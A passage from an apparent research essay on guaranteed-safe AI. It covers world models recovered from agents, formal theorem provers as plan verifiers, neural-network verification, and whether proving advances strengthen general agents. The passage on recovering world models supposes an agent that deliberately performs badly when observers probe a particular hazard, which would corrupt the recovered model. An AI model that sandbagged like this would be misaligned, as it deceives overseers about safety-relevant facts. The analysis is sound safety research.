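where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ measures how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible one. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.075. For an event with a probability of 0.001, it is at most 0.0047, which is nearly five times the probability of the event. To bring that limit down to a tenth of the event's probability, the agent would have to handle goals with about 220,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn about rare events, but a safety specification is often concerned with exactly those.

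They also tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to pursue longer goals, even though the agent still failed completely at some goals. The theorem does not apply to agents that only pursue immediate results, which can do their task perfectly without revealing anything about how the environment works.

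Two later papers examined the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. The work received funding from ARIA, the British agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme. Cifuentes warns that the extension to hidden environments is less impressive than it sounds. The goals in the proof refer to hidden facts and have no deadline, so after its first move the agent can achieve them by acting at random. If the goals referred only to things the agent can observe, it might not need to know the hidden facts.

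Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They show how to test, one transition at a time, whether an agent knows the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular result. They prove a tighter limit on the error in a model recovered from the agent's behaviour for transitions that pass the test, but the model may differ substantially from reality for the rest. The main version of their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it is better suited to checking an agent against known facts than to discovering new ones.

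This weakens an argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Some critics think the world is too complicated to model well enough for a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a dangerous AI system would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such a system is possible, good enough world models must be possible too. The theorem supports the first half of this reply. But as Lu and colleagues point out, an agent can succeed while its model of everything irrelevant to its task is completely wrong. For example, an agent could be excellent at preventing overloads without containing any information about how long a hospital's backup generator can run, which is information a verifier would need.

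Richens and colleagues hope that safety researchers can extract world models from capable agents and use them to check plans. That would save a lot of research, but there are serious obstacles. The method estimates one transition at a time, and a grid with only 30 switches has over a billion combinations of switch positions. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible harm such as a death. And it covers only agents that try to achieve the goals they are given. If an agent deliberately chose badly whenever the observer asked about a certain hazard, the recovered model would be wrong about that hazard.

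The theorem is still relevant to spillover, because if general agents can't avoid learning world models, laboratories that train such agents are already doing a kind of world-model research. The results from RoboJEPA and Dreamer 4 suggest that giving those laboratories a better world model would produce better agents, though the theorem doesn't prove this.

### Which research would strengthen agents

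Research that makes predictions more accurate, faster or reliable over longer periods would strengthen ordinary agents the most. Companies already fund this research, so a guaranteed-safe AI project doing the same work would probably produce the advances only slightly sooner. The project would also gain little ground on ordinary agents, since they could use nearly all of the improvement.

Work on language models that write world models is harder to classify. Much of the ability this requires is general programming skill, which laboratories improve anyway. Methods for fitting probabilistic programs to data are more specialised, but an agent could use the finished programs to test its plans. Bayesian learning would also help agents somewhat. An agent that noticed when its theories conflicted could stop and ask for help, which would make it more useful and safer.

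Auditing is different, because an agent can plan equally well with a model that nobody understands. Methods that help an engineer trace a prediction to its assumptions, or find the code that treats two lines' weather as independent, would add little to the agent's abilities. Developers would probably pay for them only if customers or regulators insisted. However, some features that make a model easier to understand also help agents. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a world model that represents a scene as separate objects, which is closer to how people would describe it. The model succeeded at 86.1% of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Changing only the part of V-JEPA 2.1 that makes predictions raised its score to 58.3%, so the rest of the gain presumably came from the object-based parts.

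Conservative bounds are even less useful to most agents. An agent trying to manage the grid cheaply needs to know that demand will probably be about 150 MW, and it would waste money if it planned for 250 MW every evening. Most agents also gain little from a proof that a simple model soundly simplifies a detailed one, since they can use the simple model without the proof. Makers of self-driving cars or surgical robots might want both the bounds and the proofs, but mainly to make their products safer.

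These methods still need an accurate model to be useful. A conservative bound around a poor model has to be very wide, and the verifier will then reject almost every useful plan. Someone therefore has to build an accurate model, even if researchers in guaranteed-safe AI work only on bounds and audits.

A finished world model can also help ordinary agents even if the methods used to build it do not. If engineers published an accurate, audited model of a power grid, another developer could use it to train an ordinary agent over millions of simulations. That agent would get better at running power grids but probably not at much else, so the spillover would be narrower than from a better general-purpose simulator.

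## Automated theorem proving for the verifier

Once engineers have a world model of the power grid and a safety specification, someone has to prove that each plan meets the specification within the model. People can write such proofs, but slowly. *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2019) reports that a machine-checkable proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took over 20 person-years. A grid operator who adjusted the controls once a minute would need more than half a million proofs a year if each adjustment required its own. Proving once that a controller is safe in every situation would avoid most of this work, but engineers would have to redo much of that proof whenever they changed the controller or the model.

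Testing takes less effort than formal proof but gives weaker assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing, up to software that examines a system's internal states while searching for inputs that make it fail. At levels 6 and 7, the search would eventually cover every possible input, but nobody can tell how much is left to search after a given time. A level 8 verifier provides that figure. Level 9 requires a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or higher, and consider level 9 enough for a formal proof because people only need to understand the program that checks the proof.

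### A proof that a small program can check

Suppose a pump adds at most 2 litres to a tank at each step and stops once the tank holds 90 litres. The specification requires that the tank never hold more than 92 litres.

A proof by induction shows that a claim is true at the start, and that if it is true at one step, it is true at the next. If the tank holds less than 90 litres, the pump adds at most 2 litres in one step, so the new level is below 92. If it holds between 90 and 92, the pump is off and the level doesn't rise. A tank that starts at or below 92 litres therefore never exceeds 92, however long the pump runs, which no number of simulations could establish.

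In the proof assistant Lean, with levels in whole litres, the theorem and its proof could look like this:

```lean
theorem tank_safe (v : Nat → Nat)
    (start : v 0 ≤ 92)
    (low : ∀ n, v n < 90 → v (n + 1) ≤ v n + 2)
    (high : ∀ n, 90 ≤ v n → v (n + 1) ≤ v n) :
    ∀ n, v n ≤ 92 := by
  intro n
  induction n with
  | zero => exact start
  | succ k ih =>
    by_cases h : v k < 90
    · have := low k h; omega
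    · have := high k (by omega); omega
```

Here `v n` is the level after `n` steps. The first five lines state the theorem, including three assumptions called `start`, `low` and `high`, and the rest is the proof. The command `omega` runs an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic.

Such procedures can be complicated and may have bugs, but they only produce a sequence of elementary steps. The kernel, a small, fixed part of the proof assistant, checks every step. Szegedy points out that people can therefore add arbitrarily complex software to a proof assistant without endangering the correctness of its proofs. That software can include an AI system. If the AI submitted a proof that the tank never exceeds 90 litres, the kernel would reject it, because the pump can take the tank from 89 to 91.

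Some shortcuts, such as Lean's `native_decide` command, weaken this protection. The command settles a question by running compiled code, so users have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a theorem prover from the Chinese company ByteDance. It calls the command unsafe, and its competition proofs do not use it.

The proof can't show that the pump adds at most 2 litres, because that is an assumption, `low`, taken from the world model. If a worn valve lets 4 litres through, the tank can go from 89 to 93. If rain gets in, `high` is false too. The proof certificate would still be valid in both cases, because it only shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

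The theorem may also not mean what its readers think. Division in Lean must return an answer for every input, so Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero. Suppose a specification says that the grid's total load divided by the number of working lines must stay below 200 MW. If every line fails, the result is zero, so a complete blackout meets the specification. Chen and colleagues gave one of their models a list of such "junk values" so that it could look for statements that these values had made wrong.

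### Szegedy's training loop

Provers need a lot of problems to practise on, but mathematicians have written only a tiny part of mathematics in a formal language. Szegedy proposed training a translator and a prover together, so that each would supply the other with training material. He is also a co-author of the guaranteed-safe framework, which adopts the idea. In the framework's version, the loop works roughly as follows:

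1. Language models index papers, textbooks and formal libraries in mathematics and computer science, so that later steps can retrieve relevant definitions and results.
2. A translator turns a statement from this literature into formal candidates.
3. A prover attempts to prove them, possibly using the original informal argument as a sketch.
4. The proof assistant checks each attempt.
5. If a statement is proved and helps to prove other results, as the original does, the translator trains on the translation and the prover trains on the proof.
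6. The improved models start again on harder material.

The translator needs some ability before the loop can start. Developers could train it on the few translations that people have checked. They could also train it by having it translate statements into formal language and back, then comparing the result with the original. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a system restricted to mathematics and computer science would learn little about the outside world, which they consider a safety advantage.

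Szegedy listed four ways a simple version of the loop could fail. The first translator might be too weak to start the loop. The translator might produce so many false statements that the prover runs out of statements it can prove. It might learn one field but never another, which is a danger in applying the method to power grids, since relay manuals are very different from algebra textbooks. Bad translations might also pass the filter and train the translator to produce more of them.

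In the tank example, that last failure could happen if the translator accidentally assumed that the level is both below 90 litres and above 95. No tank satisfies both conditions, so anything the theorem claims about such a tank is trivially true, and the kernel will accept the proof. Step 5 should catch the mistake, because a theorem about an impossible tank doesn't help to prove anything else. But usefulness is hard to define, and Szegedy acknowledged that his own test for a non-trivial translation was "a bit fuzzy".

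Translation into formal statements has improved a lot, but it still needs supervision. In 2022, Wu, Jiang and colleagues found in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that language models translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. In late 2025, Chen and colleagues found that their system had proved only a trivial or simplified version of some of the open problems they tested, because the formal statements were wrong. A talk published by the Topos Institute (2026) describes amazing progress in autoformalisation in 2025 that still relied on people to check or correct translations. The first remaining challenge it lists is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original.

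A prover can tolerate these mistakes much better than a verifier. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a version of the company's Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems into Lean, and trained on 80 million formal problems. The prover can still learn from a mistranslated problem by proving or refuting it, but if a safety specification is mistranslated, the resulting guarantee covers the wrong property.

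### The provers that laboratories have built

AlphaProof was the first of these systems to attract wide attention. Working with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students (Google DeepMind, 2024). *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025) reports that this result was equivalent to a silver medal, though the system needed several days of computation. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that follows AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof treats a proof command as a move and a finished proof as a win.

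AlphaProof can also keep training while it works on a hard problem. It generates variants of the problem and trains on them. For the tank, these might include a pump that adds only 1 litre or one that never stops. This makes the prover better at that kind of problem, but it takes a lot of extra computation.

Later systems rely more on ordinary mathematical language. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combines informal reasoning with formal proof. Aristotle, from the American company Harmonic, combines informal reasoning with a tree search that focuses on the most promising sequences of proof steps. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad.

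Seed-Prover 1.5 divides the work among three models. One writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language. A second turns it into a Lean outline with at least three intermediate claims, leaving their proofs blank. The third tries to prove or disprove each claim, using Lean, a search engine for existing theorems and a Python interpreter. If a claim turns out to be false, the second model revises the outline. If the third model can neither prove nor disprove a claim, the system breaks it into smaller claims in the same way.

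The third model learned by outcome-based reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and −1 otherwise. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. By itself it solved 359 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition. The complete system solved 580, so dividing problems into smaller claims and searching for longer helped considerably.

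Chen and colleagues compare it with other provers on the same benchmark:

| System | Effort per problem | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 64 attempts | 13% |
| Seed-Prover 1.0 | 18 days on one H20 chip | 50% |
| AlphaProof | 500 days on one TPU chip | 56% |
| Hilbert | about 1,840 attempts | 70% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 days on one H20 chip | 88% |

All these results date from 2025. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved only 49 of 658 problems (about 7%) in April of that year. The budgets are hard to compare because the chips differ, and they leave out training. But the improvement clearly didn't come only from larger budgets for each problem.

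Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the December 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours. These problems could not have been in its training data. Two other systems, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also formalised solutions to previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Another team formalised a result in mathematical physics in ten days, with one mathematician guiding the software.

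These provers are still too slow to approve a grid plan every minute if each plan is as hard as a Putnam problem. A proof that takes one chip ten days, or 14,400 minutes, would need 14,400 chips to finish in one minute, even if they could share the work perfectly. Most control decisions should be much easier, and engineers can prepare general theorems in advance, but the hard cases would have to wait or go to the backup controller.

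### What competition mathematics leaves out

A competition problem has a short, already precise statement and requires no reading of research papers, whereas proofs about a real controller depend on hundreds of definitions that exist only in that project. Seed-Prover 1.5's results may hint at the effect of this difference. It solved 48% of CombiBench, whose combinatorics problems often introduce new concepts, compared with 88% of PutnamBench. The comparison is rough because combinatorics is difficult for these systems anyway, and Chen and colleagues found serious errors in how CombiBench states its problems.

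Software proofs also require facts beyond the claim being proved. Suppose the pump's sensor is one step late, so the pump runs whenever the previous level was below 90. The tank, starting nearly empty, now stays below 94 litres, but induction on that claim alone fails because the claim doesn't rule out a tank that has just jumped from 89 to 93 litres and will receive another 2. The prover first has to show that the level never rises by more than 2 litres in one step. A fact that stays true throughout a program's operation is called an invariant, and finding the right ones is often the hardest part of verification. Tegmark and Omohundro note that users of Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, have to supply invariants themselves in complicated cases.

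Benchmarks from 2025 measured how well language models handle this kind of work. VERINA contains 189 tasks in which a model writes a Lean program, a specification and a proof. The best models wrote correct code for most tasks and adequate specifications for about half, but with one attempt they proved fewer than 5% of the programs correct. CLEVER has 161 problems, each requiring a verified program and a proof that the model's specification matches a hidden one. The best methods completed at most one problem from start to finish.

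In the vericoding benchmark, which Tegmark co-authored, models are given a specification and have to write only the program and its proof. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Ordinary language models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Models probably do best in Dafny because it passes most small proof steps to an automatic solver, whereas Lean usually needs more explicit instructions. Success on an older type of Dafny task, adding the missing proof hints to a finished program, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

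All these scores come from general models from 2025, and most of the tasks are short programs. Since PutnamBench scores rose from 7% to 88% in eight months, the low Lean scores may already be badly out of date. The gap between VERINA's specification and proof scores is still informative, because faster provers could close it without improving the specifications. A grid operator would get little use from a perfect proof of an inadequate specification.

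Some guarantees also have to be probabilistic. If the world model assigns a probability of at most one in a million to the pump's valve sticking open at each step, the chance that it sticks during 1,000 steps is at most one in a thousand, even if the faults are related. A proof assistant can check that inference. To support the same bound by simulation with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. The harder part of the proof is showing that the tank can overflow only if the valve sticks.

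### Proofs about neural networks

If the controller is a neural network, the verifier has to account for millions or billions of learned numbers. A common method gives each quantity in the network a range that is certain to contain its value, and then calculates the range of the output. This method is sound, but the range it gives can be much too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a program that treats the two occurrences of x separately will calculate a range of −1 to 1. If such errors doubled the width of the range at each layer, the range would be about a billion times too wide after 30 layers.

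More careful methods keep track of how quantities are related, or divide the inputs into smaller regions and check each one separately. These methods can be extremely slow. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Verifiers can rule out most of these without examining them, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of units.

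In 2017 a verifier called Reluplex proved properties of networks with 300 such units, trained to help aircraft avoid collisions. Later verifiers have handled image classifiers with over 100 million parameters, but only for narrow claims, such as that a tiny change to a particular image will not change how the network labels it. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can verify it. A claim about everything a language model might do in a conversation would be much harder to prove than one about small changes to a single image, even if the two networks were the same size.

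In an online discussion of the verification agenda, a sceptic added that the methods based on ranges become useless even for tiny models on toy tasks. Large models also run on hardware that may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because computers round intermediate results, the total can vary slightly. A verifier would have to allow for the worst possible combination of rounding errors. The sceptic thought an attacker who controlled those errors could change a model's behaviour dangerously.

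Most advocates would avoid proving anything about a large network. Tegmark and Omohundro expect deployed verified systems to generally be ordinary programs, because the inside of a language model is too messy to verify. The network would search for a good control program and a proof, and then only the program would run. In the tank example, the operator would install only a rule that stops the pump at 90 litres. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying a simplified description of the network, or dividing the system into components with separate guarantees.

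This works well when a short program can do the job. But people often use neural networks because nobody knows how to write such a program, for example to recognise a pedestrian in a photograph. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can specify safety for the whole car without defining a correct image label. The sceptic, like Zac Hatfield-Dodds, doubted that verified programs could compete.

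### Whether proving was the bottleneck

In August 2024, Steve Omohundro wrote that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He believed this would lead to a surge of safety applications.

The forecast about proving has held up well. By December 2025, Seed-Prover 1.5 could solve 80% of a set of graduate-level problems and 33% of a set at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams. Its developers still thought it was some distance from helping with important open problems, but by April 2026 other provers had formalised solutions to a few open problems. It is hard to say exactly when a system passes "PhD level", because passing an exam is very different from writing a thesis. *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, from the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, asks whether there is a single human level.

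The second part of Omohundro's forecast depends on whether a lack of proofs was holding back safety applications. In the same debate, a critic of formal verification accepted that AI would probably help with proving, but argued that the main obstacles come earlier, in modelling the world and specifying what counts as harm. One of his examples was NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. But by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, and the tool did not rule out failures caused by parachutes, dust or broken transistors.

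Biology would be much harder to model. The critic argued that to prove a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a complete proof about a DNA synthesiser, the buyer would have to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no defects or secret modifications.

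Omohundro replied that physicists already have a formal theory that covers everyday conditions, and that each branch of engineering has its own working models and design rules. He also thought the critic had misunderstood the aim, which is to design machines that are easy to verify rather than to verify arbitrary ones. Verifying a DNA synthesiser doesn't require a theory of all disease if the specification is only that the machine will refuse to make any pathogen on a known list. Hardware can detect tampering and erase its secret keys, which would help with the worry about modified machines.

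The reply is convincing for dangers that people can name in advance, but much weaker for a pathogen that isn't on the list, which a capable AI system might design. Another commenter gave a similar example from software, in which a program makes a series of requests that each look innocent but together trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server. To rule that out, the verifier would need a model of every server the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs.

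Omohundro also argued that any safety property that holds must have a formal proof, citing Gödel's completeness theorem. That theorem covers only statements that follow logically from the chosen axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in a given system of axioms. Such unprovable truths seldom matter for a controller that engineers have designed to be simple.

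Attackers are a more practical worry, because they look for ways to break the assumptions behind a proof. Omohundro himself gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. A proof about the program's logic would not rule this out unless the model included the physics of the chip. A commenter with experience in cryptography said that researchers in that field often prove a scheme secure and later discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security, even after decades of work on both.

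The two sides did find something they could test. Omohundro and a co-author of the guaranteed-safe framework had suggested designing a mechanical lock that could be proven impossible to pick, and the co-author accepted a bet that someone would succeed by the end of 2026. Some months later he put the chance below 10%, but his reason was that no suitable project had started, which is little evidence about whether such a lock is possible. A better theorem prover would have helped with only part of the job, since someone would also have to model how metal parts move and define what counts as picking a lock. One participant in the discussion expected that definition to be a large part of the difficulty.

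## Whether theorem-proving advances strengthen general AI agents

Advances in theorem proving might spill over to general AI agents, since a system that can work through a long proof might also be better at other kinds of reasoning. Some people who build these systems expect this. Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, discussed with Scientific American how a system that can write complex proofs could help lead to artificial general intelligence.

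A laboratory could use advances in theorem proving to improve an ordinary agent in three ways. It could reward a model for answers that software verifies as correct, and hope that the model learns to reason better in general. It could add formal proofs to the model's training text. Or it could apply provers' search methods to planning and programming.

### Rewards for checked answers

Developers already train ordinary AI models by rewarding answers that pass a check, and *RLPR* (2025) called this common practice for mathematics and programming. The method only requires a list of correct answers or a set of program tests. A theorem prover becomes useful when there is no short answer to compare, such as when the task is to prove that a tank never overflows.

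There is good evidence that this training helps outside the subject in which it takes place. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained one base model in several ways. Some runs used questions with known answers, while others used scores from a reward model, a second network that judges answers, as in RLHF. Every run improved every mathematics and programming score:

| Benchmark | Subject | Before | After, across the runs |
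|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 71.6 | 77.6–81.0 |
| Minerva | Mathematics | 35.7 | 46.3–50.7 |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 7.7 | 11.4–14.3 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 58.5 | 78.0–84.2 |
| MBPP | Programming | 44.1 | 56.1–62.2 |

Training on mathematics made the model better at programming. Better answer formatting explains at most part of the improvement, since reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

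However, a run that used only chat prompts and a reward model, with no reference answers, did as well on MATH500 as the run trained on checked mathematics answers. The mathematics run had only a small advantage on the hardest competition problems. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from reinforcement learning in general. A laboratory that couldn't check any mathematics would apparently still get most of it, at least for a model like this one.

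Laboratories can also extend the method to subjects such as history or contract law, without a proof assistant or other checker. In *RLPR*, the reward is the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning, so training strengthens reasoning that makes the right answer more likely.

*VeriLogic* (2026) comes closer to the spillover that people worry about, because it does use Lean in training. It trains models to answer logic questions in ordinary language. For example, a model might be told that every relay from a certain factory trips early and that a particular relay came from that factory, and have to decide whether that relay trips early. The method translates the reasoning into Lean, rewards both the complete response and each path of reasoning within it, and uses Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs. Accuracy improved consistently on six benchmarks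 with three different starting models. This shows that a proof checker can improve reasoning in ordinary language. But logic questions are already very close to formal proof, so the result is weak evidence about whether the same training would help an agent book travel or repair a database.

A better prover would mostly give laboratories more material to train on. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) argued that formal systems can ease both the lack of data in advanced mathematics and the difficulty of judging a model's work. Problems with a short final answer, which software can easily check, are common in school competitions but much rarer in research. If laboratories are running out of hard problems that software can check, a prover could supply many more. This would plausibly improve general reasoning, but there doesn't seem to be a published measurement of how much it adds to laboratories'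 existing training.

### Training on formal proofs

The most direct way to test for spillover is to train a model on formal proofs and then measure its performance on other tasks. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *From Informal to Formal*. They collected verified proofs from public code repositories in five formal languages, including Coq, Lean and Dafny, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe them in English. They turned the results into about 14,000 training examples, roughly four-fifths of which required the model to write one segment of a proof from a description.

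They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the examples. Performance on formal tasks nearly tripled in the best case, and Cao and colleagues also report improvements in ordinary mathematics, reasoning and coding. For comparison, they trained a model on UltraChat and Tulu-V3, two popular collections of general instructions and conversations. This matters because almost any extra training in following instructions can raise a small model's scores.

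It is hard to know whether the proofs caused the improvement. Formal proofs resemble computer programs, and some of the formal languages are programming languages with specifications added, so a model might get better at coding just from practising on more code. Ruling that out would require a control model trained on the same amount of ordinary code, which neither UltraChat nor Tulu-V3 provides. The English descriptions came from a much stronger model, which may also have helped, although in most examples the small model only read the description and had to write the formal text itself.

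Results from smaller and older experiments are mixed. *LeanReasoner* (2024) found that a model first trained on mathematical theorem proving did better at formal logic problems, but only if it also received some training on logic. When trained on mathematics alone, it kept trying commands such as `ring` and `linarith`, which help with algebra and inequalities but not with logic puzzles. *Let's Reason Formally* (2025) claims that mixing formal and ordinary reasoning improves a model's mathematics, though this is transfer between fairly similar skills.

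*LIME* (2021) found that training a model on MetaMathStep, a set of formal reasoning tasks, helped somewhat with IsarStep, a set written in a different formal language, but training on IsarStep did not help with MetaMathStep at all. Even for IsarStep, training on MetaMathStep helped much less than training on simple artificial puzzles, which took a fortieth of the computation. These models were tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models, but it shows that skill at one kind of formal proof need not carry over even to another kind.

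Specialised training can also make a model worse at other things. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a prover trained without general data in the middle stage. Its developers list this as a limitation because they believe a model needs continued training on general data to maintain its broader abilities. Someone who copied the weights of such a prover might therefore get a disappointing agent. Adding a copy of its training data to a general model's training would be more useful, if formal proofs help at all.

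A convincing experiment would train one copy of a large model on formal proofs and another on the same number of tokens of ordinary mathematics and code, then compare them on tasks that take an agent hours. *MathAdv* (2026) provides some of the tests needed, with 321 advanced problems that test knowledge, informal reasoning and formal proof separately. No published experiment of this kind seems to measure agent tasks, at any model size. The claim that training on formal proofs makes better agents rests on modest results in related subjects.

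### Methods for finding proofs

Provers and coding agents both divide a large task into smaller ones, try something, read the error message and revise. *daVinci-Prover* trains decomposition, search and revision as separate skills that support one another, all of which would be useful to a coding agent. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies the same ideas to software. It uses the Dafny verifier to reward a model, first for a single attempt and then over several turns in which the model can read the verifier's error messages. For Lean, it repeatedly splits a difficult proof about a program into easier ones.

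However, the similarity between the methods doesn't show which field is helping the other. AlphaProof's design is based on AlphaZero, and Seed-Prover 1.5 calls tools in a loop much as coding agents do. In those cases, theorem proving gained from general AI research. The daVinci-Prover paper studies transfer from writing whole proofs to proving interactively, which doesn't involve an ordinary agent.

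This kind of learning may transfer unevenly, though. Lean checks every step immediately and reliably, and good tests do much the same for a program. But an agent that negotiates with a supplier may wait days for a reply and can't be sure what a polite refusal means. It also can't undo its mistakes by trying again, so trying hundreds of variations, as a prover does, would work badly.

### General models that prove theorems

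Advances in general models can also benefit theorem provers. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to a then unreleased "internal frontier model" and says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published Lean proofs of many of the results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of them.

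Earlier provers needed elaborate search software and long computations for each problem. If one agent can now settle an open research problem from one prompt, most of the proving ability is in the model itself, and a team that wants a verifier may not need to build a prover. The release doesn't show how the model acquired that ability, so we can't tell from it whether training on formal proofs helped. OpenAI staff also do some of the work in these projects. They helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs for an earlier set of results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

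The success rate was also low for a tool that has to work every time. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372, or roughly 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of those 372 as claimed full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems. Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, and a proof about a grid controller would usually be much easier. But a grid operator needs to know how often the verifier fails on routine questions, and a list of the model's greatest successes doesn't show that.

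A more informative test would give a specialised prover and a general model the same Lean problems in the same month with the same computing budget. No such comparison seems to have been published in 2026. Combining scores from different papers is not a good substitute. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, warns that comparisons between generations of models have to allow for differences in training data, prompts, tools and computing budgets, and for the possibility that a model has already seen the problems. It also points out that better informal mathematics doesn't by itself show that a model can write formal proofs.

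Experiments support that warning. *MA-LoT* (2025) found that training a prover only on reasoning in ordinary language hardly improved its Lean proofs, while adding Lean examples improved them markedly. *MathCoPilot* (2026) tested general models from the Gemini, GPT and Opus families on problems from a formal benchmark. Writing an informal proof before the Lean version raised their successes from 10 to 20 out of 63 attempts, but about two-thirds still failed. On one problem about an integral, all three models found the right argument but left a placeholder for part of the Lean proof. The paper attributes such failures partly to missing libraries of formal mathematics.

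Those models had only one turn to write each proof, so the scores probably understate what they could do with Lean's feedback. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents software that gives a model this kind of help without further training. The software states the problem in Lean, checks whether the statement still means the same thing, and determines whether a failure calls for new mathematics or only a repair to the Lean code. With an open-weight reasoning model of 7 billion parameters, it solved all six problems from the 2026 olympiad. The result is partly due to the software, but it is still remarkable for a model small enough to run on a single good graphics card.

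Specialised data can still make a large difference on unfamiliar material. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) tested models inside real Lean projects, some of which contain tens of thousands of lines of code. Training on 3,431 tasks from other projects raised the share of complete proofs from 11% to 20%, and the share of statements that agreed with the project's own version from 30% to 39%. A verified grid controller would be a similarly unfamiliar project. General models will probably supply most of the proving ability but still need a safety team to adapt them.

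### What people have checked since the release

Roughly 156 of OpenAI's 372 main results, or about 42%, came with a complete Lean proof that people outside OpenAI can check with Lean's kernel. Someone has already done this for one of the most striking results, which says that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so it is unlikely to mean something other than the intended result. But they wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed, for the collection as a whole, that the formal statements matched the original problems.

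The results without Lean proofs are less certain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. A proof assistant catches this kind of mistake. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI revised another 14 papers and that a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

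By the end of November the formalised share was still about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that had no Lean proof. Many of the manuscripts are so badly written that experts struggle to read them, which will slow checking by hand.

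Even a valid Lean proof can cause confusion. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not match the argument in its paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

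Mathematicians have good reason to be annoyed by this, because they want to understand why the theorem is true. A grid operator needs to know that the plan is safe, and would lose nothing if the explanation described a different proof, provided that the formal statement was right. But checking a specification for a power grid would be much harder than checking nine lines that use a standard definition.

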